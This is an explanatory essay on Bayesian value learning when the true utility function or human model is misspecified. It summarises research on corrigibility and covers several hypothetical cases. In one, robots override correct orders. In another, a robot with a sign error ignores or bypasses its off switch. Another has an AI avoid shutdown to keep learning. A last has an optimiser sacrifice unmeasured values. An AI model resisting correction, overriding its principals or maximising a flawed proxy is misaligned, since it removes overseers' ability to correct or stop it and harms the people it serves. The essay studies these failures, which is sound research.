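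Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem concerns one particular truth rather than an average over truths. It assumes independent observations and two further conditions. First, there must be statistical tests that distinguish this truth from everything outside a chosen neighbourhood, with error rates that fall to zero as data accumulate. Second, the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, with distance measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The posterior probability of the chosen neighbourhood then goes to 1. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes this theorem as the basis of many modern results. Kleijn gives an example in which no prior meets the second condition but the posterior is still consistent, so that condition is not necessary.

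The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a hypothesis Q from the truth P is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It is the average number of bits by which one observation favours the truth over Q, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. The divergence is 0 if Q gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. Take someone who wants tea and picks it 80% of the time. The hypothesis that they want coffee gives tea only 20%, so its divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits.

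This distance compares predictions of behaviour, so two utility functions that predict the same behaviour are at distance 0, no matter how differently they would lead the agent to act. No amount of such data will distinguish them. The independence assumption is also strong for people, because they get tired, learn, and react to the robot.

### When every candidate is false

If the truth has no probability anywhere near it, the posterior cannot be consistent, but it usually doesn't stay spread out either. Compare two false candidates, Q₁ and Q₂. Each observation x multiplies the odds between them by Q₁(x)/Q₂(x). In bits, Q₁ therefore gains on average

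D(P ‖ Q₂) − D(P ‖ Q₁)

per observation. If Q₁ is closer to the truth, this is positive and the gains add up, so the odds in its favour grow exponentially. The speed depends only on the difference between the two errors. Both errors can be enormous and the agent will still become certain.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses, but that this set may have several members and the posterior need not settle within it. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which it does settle on a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to hypotheses that no finite list of numbers can describe. In their setting, the posterior concentrates near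 the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, at a speed that depends on how rich the hypothesis space is and how much prior probability lies close to the best hypothesis.

### Tea in the morning, coffee in the evening

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, "always tea" and "always coffee", with a prior of 1/2 each, and assumes that people pick the drink they want 80% of the time. The person in fact wants tea in the morning and coffee in the evening. The robot observes 60 mornings and 40 evenings, and the person always picks the drink they want, so it sees 60 teas and 40 coffees.

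At 80% reliability, each choice again shifts the odds by a factor of 4, so after 100 choices the odds for "always tea" are 4⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰ = 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion to 1.

The divergences give the same figure. If we count only how often each drink is chosen, the true frequencies are 60% tea and 40% coffee. "Always tea" predicts 80% and 20%, a divergence of 0.15 bits from the truth, while "always coffee" is 0.55 bits away. The difference of 0.4 bits per choice adds up to 40 bits over 100 choices, which is a factor of 2⁴⁰, or 4²⁰.

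The robot no longer expects to gain enough from asking to make up for the 0.1 it loses each time. Even a perfectly reliable answer would help only if the robot's favourite were wrong, and it would then turn a −1 into a +1. The robot gives this a probability of about one in a trillion, so it expects to gain only about two trillionths from the answer. It has nothing left to learn within its hypothesis space, so it serves tea at all hours. It expects almost exactly 1 per drink, but with the same mix of mornings and evenings it averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it had asked every time, it would have averaged 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

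A person looking at the same record would notice that it has too many coffees for someone who always wants tea and slips one time in five. That person should choose coffee about 20 times in 100, and the chance of 40 or more coffees is about 4 in a million. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and "always coffee" fits even worse. The poor fit of both candidates lowers P(D), which cancels out of the odds.

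The conclusion also depends on the robot's working hours. With 40 mornings and 60 evenings, it would have been just as sure of "always coffee". Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* makes the same point with a straight line fitted to a curve: the best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data come from, and more data from the same stretch don't help. The paper also gives an example much like the robot's, in which shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days but the model leaves out temperature. Such a model may attribute the preference to something that happens to coincide with warm weather. Or it may infer that shoppers care little which drink they get, since noise can more easily explain their varying choices if the differences in utility are small.

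When the two candidates are equally wrong, the robot can still become nearly certain of one of them. Suppose there are 50 mornings and 50 evenings, and the person really does slip one time in five. On average the person chooses tea and coffee equally often, but a lead of 8 for one drink is not unusual, and it gives odds of 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. As the choices go on, the lead switches between the drinks, and the robot goes from near-certainty about one to near-certainty about the other. In *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, Yang and Zhu (2018) investigated why Bayesian methods give implausibly high probabilities to particular family trees of species. They found that when the competing models were about equally wrong, the method also tended to favour one strongly and reject the rest.

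A confident posterior can be informative even when every candidate is false. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* describes a test in which researchers compared models of how nerve cells connect, after removing the model that had generated the data. The posterior went almost entirely to one or two of the remaining models, and these were mostly ones that resembled the missing model. Nearly all the models that ended with probability 0 were among the least similar to it. The ranking was therefore sound, as is the drinks robot's, because "always tea" is the better of its two hypotheses. The harm comes from treating the top hypothesis's probability as the probability that it is true.

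Not every false assumption leads to a wrong answer. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a statistician who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve through the data. A value learner with a slightly wrong model of how people make mistakes might likewise learn the right utility function.

The posterior can fail to settle on the candidate closest to the truth, even in textbook problems. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted ordinary regression models, which assume the same amount of noise in every observation, to data in which the noise varied. As the data increased, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with more and more terms. Bervoets, Faure and Renou, working in Berk's setting, identify a way in which an agent with a false model can benefit from departing from Bayes' rule.

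### How small can the prior be?

Suppose the robot also considers a third candidate, "tea in the morning, coffee in the evening", with a prior of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The other two candidates share the rest equally. The new candidate makes the same predictions as "always tea" in the mornings and the opposite predictions in the evenings, so each evening coffee multiplies its odds against "always tea" by 4 (2 bits). After ten mornings of tea and ten evenings of coffee, the new candidate is more probable than either of the others. After the full 60 mornings and 40 evenings, its odds against "always tea" are 2⁶¹ to 1. If its prior were 0, its probability would stay at 0 however many choices the robot observed.

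A utility function with a prior of 2⁻ᵏ generally needs about k bits of evidence to become as probable as one whose prior was near 1. If the first function is the true one and the person slips one time in five, a choice on which the two disagree adds 2 bits in its favor four times in five and subtracts 2 bits otherwise, which averages the 1.2 bits worked out above. Overcoming a prior of 2⁻²⁰ then takes about 17 such choices, and overcoming a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 83. The theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart relates prior probability to evidence in a similar way, since it allows the prior probability near the best candidate to shrink exponentially as the number of observations grows.

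Hutter gives a version that does not require observations to be independent. If the true hypothesis is on a countable list and has prior probability w, the agent's expected prediction errors, summed over all time, are at most ln(1/w). The error on a given day is the sum, over the possible observations, of (√p − √q)², where p is the observation's true probability and q is the agent's. For w = 2⁻²⁰, the limit is 13.9. A day on which the robot gives tea a 20% probability when the true probability is 80% adds 0.4 to the total, so the expected number of such days is at most about 35.

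These figures are encouraging, since a moderate amount of data can overcome even a tiny prior, but they are less encouraging for human values as a whole. Suppose it takes a million bits to write down what someone wants, about as much as a short book. At 1.2 bits a choice and ten choices a day, collecting the evidence would take more than two centuries. Richer evidence would help, because a sentence carries far more information than a choice between two drinks.

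Hutter's limit applies to prediction errors regardless of how much harm they do, so a robot that throws out the coffee machine in the first week has made only one mistake.

The arithmetic also assumes that evidence arrives whether or not the agent seeks it. Suppose the person drinks whatever the robot brings without comment, so the robot has to ask, which reduces utility by 0.1. The robot gives the morning-and-evening candidate a probability of one in a million and "always tea" the rest. If the morning-and-evening candidate is true, a perfectly reliable answer would gain 2 on each later evening, so the expected gain is two millionths per evening. The answer would have to stay useful for 50,000 evenings, or 137 years, to make up for the loss from asking. The robot therefore never asks, and never receives the ten evenings' worth of evidence. When gathering evidence reduces utility, a prior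 probability can be positive and satisfy the theorems but still be too small for the agent to seek the evidence it needs.

### A prior over all programs

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objects to the straight-line example, arguing that an AI capable of learning human values would have to be capable of scientific research, and that any competent researcher would stop fitting a straight line to an obvious parabola and try other kinds of curve. But a Bayesian agent can only try curves to which it has given some prior probability, so the commenter is in effect asking for a very broad prior.

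The broadest prior in common use is one that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives each hypothesis a probability of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in a fixed programming language. Every computable hypothesis gets a probability above 0, and simpler ones get more. Hutter points out that such a prior already includes theories that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody has to add them later. Even when the truth is not computable, its predictions are nearly as good as those of any computable mixture of hypotheses. In debates about value learning, some people therefore regard the choice of prior as solved in principle, because an agent could start with a Solomonoff prior over utility functions and learn the rest from data.

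No machine can compute this prior. Finding the shortest program for something requires knowing which shorter programs eventually produce it and which run forever, and no general procedure can determine this. One can approximate the prior by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this solution conflicts with the answer to a different problem, the choice of programming language.

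In most languages, "print 0 for ever" is a shorter program than "print ten 0s, then 1s for ever". But someone could design a language in which the second is shorter, and a prior that favours shorter programs in that language would favour a switch after the tenth 0. The choice of language also affects which wants the prior favours. "Tea for life" and "tea until the age of seventy, then coffee" predict the same choices until the seventieth birthday, so until then only the prior can decide between them. Defenders of the prior reply that the priors for different languages converge as data accumulate. Neth points out that computable approximations to them do not always converge. The priors that do converge cannot be computed, and the choice of a usable approximation remains partly a matter of taste. Hutter grants that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary and that practical approximations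 are crude, but still recommends the prior as a standard to aim at. Hutter also advises feeding in everything already known before the first prediction, so that the sequence is never short.

A more basic difficulty for value learning is that nobody observes the number a utility program outputs. Solomonoff's programs predict the next observation, so the agent can test them against it. To test a utility program, the agent also needs a human model that turns utilities into probabilities of choices, and the Solomonoff prior doesn't supply one.

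Someone must also decide what a utility program takes as its input. If the input is the robot's camera images, the candidates assign utilities to images, so a convincing fake image of someone enjoying tea gets the same utility as a real one. If the input is the state of the world, the program must fit the format of a particular world model, which the agent may later replace. Neth mentions in a footnote that predictions depend on how one turns a real problem into a string of 0s and 1s, and sets the matter aside. That may be reasonable for predicting strings, but for utility functions the choice of input determines what the candidates assign utility to.

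Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that much remains unsettled even after that choice. They start from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which plans with a Solomonoff-style prior over environments and maximises an external reward. They replace the reward with a utility function over histories of actions and observations. The designer supplies this function, so the agent does not have to learn it.

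Some programs in AIXI's prior predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. The designer must either assign a utility to histories that end early, which amounts to assigning a utility to the agent's death, or handle the missing predictions another way. Some utility functions also have no best plan. Suppose the agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. Whichever step it plans to press at, pressing one step later would be better. A prior over all utility programs would include such functions. Wyeth and Hutter exclude them by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make almost no difference.

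The commenter who wanted an AI to reason like a scientist asked only for an approximation to AIXI that fits on a real computer. Such an agent has to leave out most programs. Another comment on the same essay suggests that a model with no errors might have to include every neuron in a person's brain, and a program that long would be among the first excluded.

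## What does an agent do when the true utility function is missing from its prior?

An agent that fits on a real computer has to leave most utility functions out of its prior, and the true one may well be among them. The robot that served tea at all hours had this problem, and it got four drinks in ten wrong. A person served the wrong drink would normally complain, and much of the case for value learning rests on the hope that the agent would respond to the complaint. From 2017 on, researchers tested this hope in small formal models and found that an agent often can't use a complaint about something it has no hypothesis for.

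### Overruling good orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives an order at every step and then decides whether to follow it. Each action is described by numbers called features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The person giving the orders knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from past orders, some of which are mistakes.

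If the robot's assumptions are correct, choosing the action with the highest expected reward works at least as well on average as obeying. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. Milli and colleagues used the term "autonomy advantage" for the extra reward a robot gains compared with one that always obeys, so a robot must sometimes disobey to have any advantage. In their simulations, a robot with the right features gradually learned to disobey only when the order was a mistake.

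Each simulated person had ten randomly drawn weights, and the robot chose among ten actions at every step. The person was noisily rational, and was about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth 2 less.

The researchers then gave the robot the wrong list of features. Some robots had up to ten extra features that the person didn't care about. After ten steps these robots were too obedient and let mistakes pass that they could have corrected, but after 100 steps the loss had disappeared, because a robot can learn that a feature has a weight of 0. Other robots lacked features that the person did care about. They were too disobedient from the start and could do worse than a robot that just followed orders. Hadfield-Menell reports in the thesis version of this work that these robots were still overriding good orders after 100 steps.

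Suppose a robot serves tea in small, medium and large cups. It assumes that the reward is proportional to the amount of tea, and is unsure only of the weight, which may be negative if the person dislikes tea. The large cup is best if the weight is positive, and the small cup is best if it is negative. The person orders a medium, because a large cup would keep them awake. No weight makes the medium cup better than both of the others, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings a small or a large one. If the person repeats the order, the robot infers that they hardly care about size, but a weight even slightly above or below zero still makes it bring the wrong cup. The robot could have explained the first order if its reward function had included a second feature, "keeps the person awake". Milli and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind never follows an order that is not the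 best action for any of its candidate reward functions.

They concluded that designers should give a robot too many features rather than too few, and suggested a way for it to notice that some are missing. This is consistent with how priors work, since evidence can overcome a prior probability of one in a million but not a prior of zero. However, the advice only helps with features that somebody has thought of. Later work on learning rewards generally still starts from a list of features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, assumes that the robot already has a set of candidate features, and uses explanations to prompt people for further demonstrations where the earlier ones left a feature's weight unclear.

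### A sign error

A robot can also have the right features and still misunderstand what they are worth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a game around a single programming mistake. ("Corrigible" is the usual word in this field for an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

The robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. The person recommends an action, and the robot then decides what to do. Without advice, the risky action is worth −24 on average, so a correctly programmed robot would take the safe action and earn 1. With good advice, it earns 2 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 1.5, so it has good reason to listen.

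There is a 10% chance, however, that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The result is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends.

In 5% of games, the sign is wrong and θ is 1. The person then loses 50, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of games can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected reward. The best expected reward is about −1.05, because the safe action is the best one available in the 45% of games where the sign is right and θ is 1. With these rewards, the robot would be worth using only if the chance of a sign error were below about 6%.

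The theorems that favour deference do not cover this robot. The off-switch robot gains from waiting only if it thinks its plan might be bad, but the faulty robot assigns zero probability to the risky action being the worse choice. It may correctly infer from the person's advice that θ is 1, but this only raises its estimate of the risky action's value from 28, the average of 2 and 54, to 54. The proof by Milli and colleagues that departing from orders does not lower the expected reward assumes that the robot has the right posterior over reward functions. Neither this proof nor Doob's convergence theorem guarantees anything about a truth that the prior leaves out.

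In later variants, Carey added an off switch and incentives for the robot to obey it, but found that a faulty robot might still ignore or bypass the switch. Carey also found that rewarding the robot for stopping could make it stop when nothing was wrong.

Carey chose the numbers to produce a failure, so the game shows that such failures are possible but does not show how common they are. The error is plausible, though, because both formulas give 2 when θ is 0, and a tester who tried only that case would miss it. Carey argues more broadly that people want an off switch for occasions when everything else has gone wrong, and that a guarantee that holds only if the prior and the reward function are free of errors fails on those occasions. To keep the guarantee, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no real machine can do Bayesian reasoning over all possible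 worlds and values.

### What the candidates all ignore

In Carey's game, the loss was 50 because Carey set it at 50. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which there is no limit to the loss an agent can cause merely by ignoring something people care about.

In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Instead of the true utility function, the robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. It then keeps increasing the proxy utility for as long as it can.

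Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. It affects four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at 100 or less. The designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the others, which gives a utility of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 20, where all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. Utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility also rose, levelled off and then fell, for every pair of attributes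 that the designers might have measured.

The loss stops there because pushing diversity below 0 would free no more resources. For losses without limit, the theorem has two conditions.

- For every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
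- At least one of the attributes that the proxy ignores can fall far enough.

Then optimising the proxy can bring true utility down to any given level or lower, provided an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if the attributes' contributions to utility add up, each attribute has diminishing returns, and all of them draw on the same resources.

Suppose a household robot's utility function includes tidiness but not quiet, and the robot can gain a unit of tidiness only by giving up a unit of quiet. An amount s of either gives the household 1 − 2⁻ˢ units of utility, so each further unit adds half as much as the one before. If tidiness starts at −2 and quiet at 2, the household's utility is −3 + 0.75 = −2.25. Two exchanges bring both to 0 and the household's utility to 0, which is the best possible. After ten more, tidiness is 10 and quiet is −10, and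 the household's utility is about 1 − 1,023 = −1,022. The last exchange added about a thousandth of a unit of utility through tidiness and removed 512 units through the loss of quiet.

A milder version of this problem arises in the economics of contracts. Hadfield-Menell cites Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's example of teachers' pay. Teachers paid according to test scores will spend less time on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better even though the scores are easy to observe.

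Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has one fixed proxy, whereas a value learner has many candidate utility functions. But the value learner maximises a weighted average of its candidates, and if they all ignore quiet, so does the average. Even if the learner is extremely unsure how much tidiness is worth, that uncertainty gives it no reason to preserve quiet. Once its posterior settles, it has a fixed proxy of the kind the theorem describes.

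The result depends on the robot never stopping its optimisation. If it had stopped after the first two exchanges, it would have done only good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute the proxy ignores exactly as it was, so that any gain measured by a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard to arrange, since the robot would have to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed for it. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy, which works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up.

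### Nearly right

The philosopher Sven Neth pointed out that a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be wrong because it simplifies how they combine. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and two others. In its model, researchers train an agent until its utility function passes some test of closeness to the human one, and the agent then optimises the world with ever greater power. The paper calls the agent's function catastrophic if this drives true utility to its lowest possible value, whatever the starting point and optimisation method.

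Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People assign a utility of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 to turning only the second, 0.4 to turning only the first, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. An agent that agrees about the first three settings but assigns 1 to the crash will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues proved that in any finite world where people do not value all states equally and give no state a utility of 1, an error about a single state is enough to cause a catastrophe. A test that excluded every catastrophic function would therefore have to demand perfect agreement, which with twenty switches means checking more than a million settings.

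A second theorem is less pessimistic. Suppose people consider some states perfect, and use at least three different values in all. A catastrophic function must then be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. If 300 states out of 1,000 are perfect, it must be wrong about 301, so a test that limits disagreement to 30% would exclude it. People who are easily pleased are safer. (An agent that passed could still choose badly, since it might value some terrible state as highly as the perfect ones.)

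When the world can vary continuously, no such test is strict enough. Cross and colleagues take the human utility function and add a very narrow spike at its lowest point. The two functions agree almost everywhere, but a powerful optimiser will find the spike.

Their third result covers an agent that cares about all the right attributes but trades them off differently. Suppose a restaurant's owners value satisfaction twice as much as meals served, its AI manager does the reverse, and the two quantities can add up to at most 10. The manager serves 10 units of meals and provides no satisfaction, which is worth 10 to the owners, when they could have had 20. Such an agent always ends up at a point where no attribute can rise without another falling, and some set of trade-offs would lead it to any such point. The worst case is therefore whichever of these points the owners value least, which here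 is worth 10 to them. An empty restaurant with no satisfied customers would be worth 0, but no manager who cared about both things would choose it. Total catastrophe requires an oddly shaped set of possible outcomes, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, though complete safety requires an equally odd one.

These theorems are about which functions exist, and they don't give the probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues expect that, among the functions that pass a strict test, the most natural ones are well aligned. One might quantify this expectation with a prior that favours simple functions, but they note that the number would depend on the choice of programming language.

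Unlike the agents in these theorems, a value learner has some protection because it can consider more than one utility function. Suppose the railway agent considers both functions and gives the true one a probability of w. Letting both trains go straight on has an expected utility of 0.9, because the functions agree about it. The crash has an expected utility of 1 − w, so the agent causes it only if w is below 0.1. Watching people choose among the three safe settings would never change w, since both functions predict the same choices. Whether the agent causes a crash therefore depends on its prior: it won't if the prior gives the true function even 20%, but it will if the prior leaves that function out.

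Small errors can also be harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person who is slightly mistaken about the purpose of a task. If some candidate close to the true reward function explains the person's behaviour in every environment under study, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. The two papers are compatible because they measure closeness differently. This one assumes that the reward function's parameters are nearly right, which limits the error everywhere, whereas a spike is a huge error in one small place.

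### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that uncertainty about utility would not make an agent defer for long, because the agent expects to finish learning. This argument is called the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that considers three possibilities equally likely: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley). The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence against blue paperclips, so suppose the AI now gives each of the other two possibilities a probability of 1/2. If the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, then making either product, or half of each, has an expected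 utility of 0.5. If the AI lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they want. The AI should not resist if it expects this to be worth more than 0.5. With a million equally likely candidates, a guess would have an expected utility of only a millionth, and almost anything people did would be better.

But the AI can instead avoid the switch, find out which product people prefer, and then make it, which is worth nearly 1. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, the AI will still fill the world with one or the other, in a colour they like.

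Yudkowsky thinks designers could not prevent this by making the AI believe that it cannot learn any more. The AI has a reason to hand control to people only if it expects their behaviour to serve the right utility function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them. If their behaviour served no particular candidate, the AI would have nothing to learn from it, but it would also have no reason to hand over control. An AI that can foresee how its learning will end may even resist being switched off now, so that it is still running when the learning ends.

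Ivan Vendrov, who defended the utility-uncertainty approach, replied that Yudkowsky's example mixes two problems. The AI's three candidates don't include the true human utility function, and every advocate of the approach agrees that they must. If they did, he argued, an AI that resisted being switched off would do so because it expected to serve people better than they would serve themselves. Switching it off would then be a loss to them unless the AI was mistaken, in which case it would have an ordinary false belief, and more capable systems should have fewer of those. Vendrov acknowledged that false beliefs could also come from bugs, which threaten almost any approach, and from commercial pressure to build systems that act effectively rather than judge accurately.

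The tea robot illustrates both arguments. When it gave tea a probability of 0.8 and the person misjudged one plan in five, waiting for approval and serving at once were both worth 0.6. After the person answers "tea" a second time, the probability rises to 0.94. Serving at once is now worth 0.88 and waiting only 0.74, so the robot stops deferring after two answers. If the person wants tea, this is an improvement, because they would mostly have used the off switch by mistake. But if the person wants water, and said "tea" only because the robot offered nothing else, waiting would have a true value of −0.2, because the person would stop the robot four times in five. The robot instead serves the tea at once, which is worth −1.

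Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that Vendrov had set aside the case that worried people. Uncertainty about utility does not by itself make an AI accept correction once it has seen all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to find, and hoped that an AI that accepted correction would make one unnecessary. They expect that the prior will be wrong or that the data won't settle what people value, so an argument that assumes a good prior doesn't help them.

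Vendrov's reply shows that fully updated deference is not a separate flaw in value learning. If the prior includes the true utility function and the agent's model of humans is sound, the agent stops deferring when it has little left to learn from people. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the agent also stops deferring if the true function is missing, and that it cannot tell which of the two cases it is in.

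In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell and Yudkowsky discussed an essay's suggestion that learning preferences only moves the difficulty from stating the preferences to stating the rules for inferring them. Russell argued that this is still progress, just as writing an algorithm to find the square root of a trillion-digit number and proving it correct is progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that nobody has such a rule yet. He added that an AI whose rule leads it to the wrong utility function has no more reason to accept being switched off than one that started with the wrong function. Russell maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original work on assistance games.

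The essay claims that the same reasoning applies if the learned utility function is only 1% wrong, or 0.1%. The AI would still refuse to be switched off, but how much that matters depends on which outcomes the function gets wrong. An AI that slightly overvalues biscuits would be safer without an off switch than one that assigns very high utility to a train crash.

Christiano saw two ways to remain hopeful about the approach. One is to solve the other difficulties of value learning. The other is to believe that the limit is far off, so that an AI would still be learning and deferring throughout the period that matters. He understood Russell to hold the second kind of view, in which cognitive science might improve models of people quickly enough to keep up with AI, so that at each stage the best prior anyone could write down would be good enough for the systems then in use.

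## How wrong can the agent be about the way people choose?

An agent needs a good model of how people choose as much as it needs a good prior. Even if its prior gives the true utility function plenty of probability, the agent can learn the wrong one if it misinterprets people's choices.

Suppose the robot gives tea and coffee a probability of 1/2 each, and the person wants coffee. The robot is holding a teapot when it asks, so the person politely answers "tea" 60% of the time. The robot assumes, as before, that answers are right 80% of the time. After 60 answers of "tea" and 40 of "coffee", it puts the odds that the person wants tea at about 1.1 trillion to 1, the same as when the truth was missing from its prior.

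Some errors do less harm. Suppose the person is absent-minded instead of polite, and answers "coffee" 60% of the time. The robot reaches the same odds, this time for coffee. The correct odds are 1.5²⁰, about 3,300 to 1, so the robot is far too confident but serves the right drink. Its overconfidence does more harm early on. The robot stops asking once one drink is two answers ahead. It expects to be right 94% of the time at that point, but with answers this unreliable it is right only 69% of the time.

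### Actions, knowledge and plans

In a sequel to Steinhardt's essay on latent variables, Steinhardt and Evans list three things an agent can easily get wrong about a person: which actions they could take, what they knew, and what long-term plan they were following.

If someone never uses the cups on the top shelf because they can't reach them, a robot that thinks the cups are within reach will conclude that the person dislikes them. The robot also has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind, which a video doesn't record. An agent that uses standard software to label actions adopts whatever answer the software's designers assumed.

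Mistakes about knowledge are just as easy to make. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the agent assumes that they knew, it will infer that they wanted a walk and not a drink. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be useless may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it. Designers can give an agent a model of false beliefs, but the usual ones don't explain why people forget some strings of characters and remember others. (Beliefs that differ because the person and the agent use different concepts are harder still.)

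Steinhardt and Evans give an example of a long-term plan in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An agent that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. If it gives each boring day a probability of 0.99 and the last day 0.01, the whole record has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. A rival model that includes the goal but is vague about the details might give each day's action a probability of 0.94. The record's probability is then 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021, so Bayes' rule favours the first model even though it has the person's values wrong.

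More data of the usual kind may not help. Internet companies hold many short snapshots of different people, which don't show how one person's plan unfolds. Steinhardt and Evans compare these snapshots to election polls. If a candidate gains two points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% left. Companies that follow individuals for years see mainly what those people do online. Their records may show a student reading course notes every night, but not the exam or job the notes were for.

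### Alice puts off a task

Steinhardt and Evans also worked out what an agent would infer from procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working on it lowers her utility by 1, and waiting has no effect on it. Finishing by the deadline earns her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows each day. She waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth. The agent watches her each day and tries to infer R.

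A fully rational Alice would never do this. She would do the task on the first day if it were worth the effort, and otherwise never do it. An agent that assumes noisy rationality therefore treats each day of waiting as evidence that R is small. If we fix the noise at the tea robot's 80%, each day multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by 4. Starting from even odds, they reach 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1 after six days.

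Steinhardt and Evans let their agent estimate the amount of noise as well as R. After six days it was still very confident that the task was worth less to Alice than the work it took. When she finished on the ninth and last day, its estimate of R jumped back to about where it had started, so it had learned almost nothing about what she wanted. It could explain the whole sequence only by supposing that she acted largely at random.

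A second agent allowed for the possibility that Alice discounts the future hyperbolically. Standard models use exponential discounting, which gives a reward t days away a weight of γᵗ. Hyperbolic discounting gives it a weight of

1 / (1 + kt),

where k measures impatience. This weight falls steeply over the first few days and slowly after that. Studies of people and other animals generally find that it describes them better.

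Suppose k = 1, finishing is worth 2.5 to Alice, and the reward arrives the day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so she decides to wait. The next morning the numbers are the same, and she puts it off again. The ninth day is her last chance, and 0.25 is better than nothing, so she works. (With exponential discounting, a day's delay would multiply the value of the whole plan by γ, so if the plan were worth carrying out, it would be best to do it at once.) The agent that allowed for this pattern never became confident that Alice didn't care about the task.

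Even hyperbolic discounting is not a complete model of how a person chooses. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has utility −1, exercising one step later has utility −16, and the benefits a step after that have utility 30. With k = 1, a utility t steps away is divided by 1 + t, so the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would prefer to go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. A resolute person buys it and sticks to the plan. An agent that sees someone decline the membership has to judge whether they dislike exercise or expect that they wouldn't follow through.

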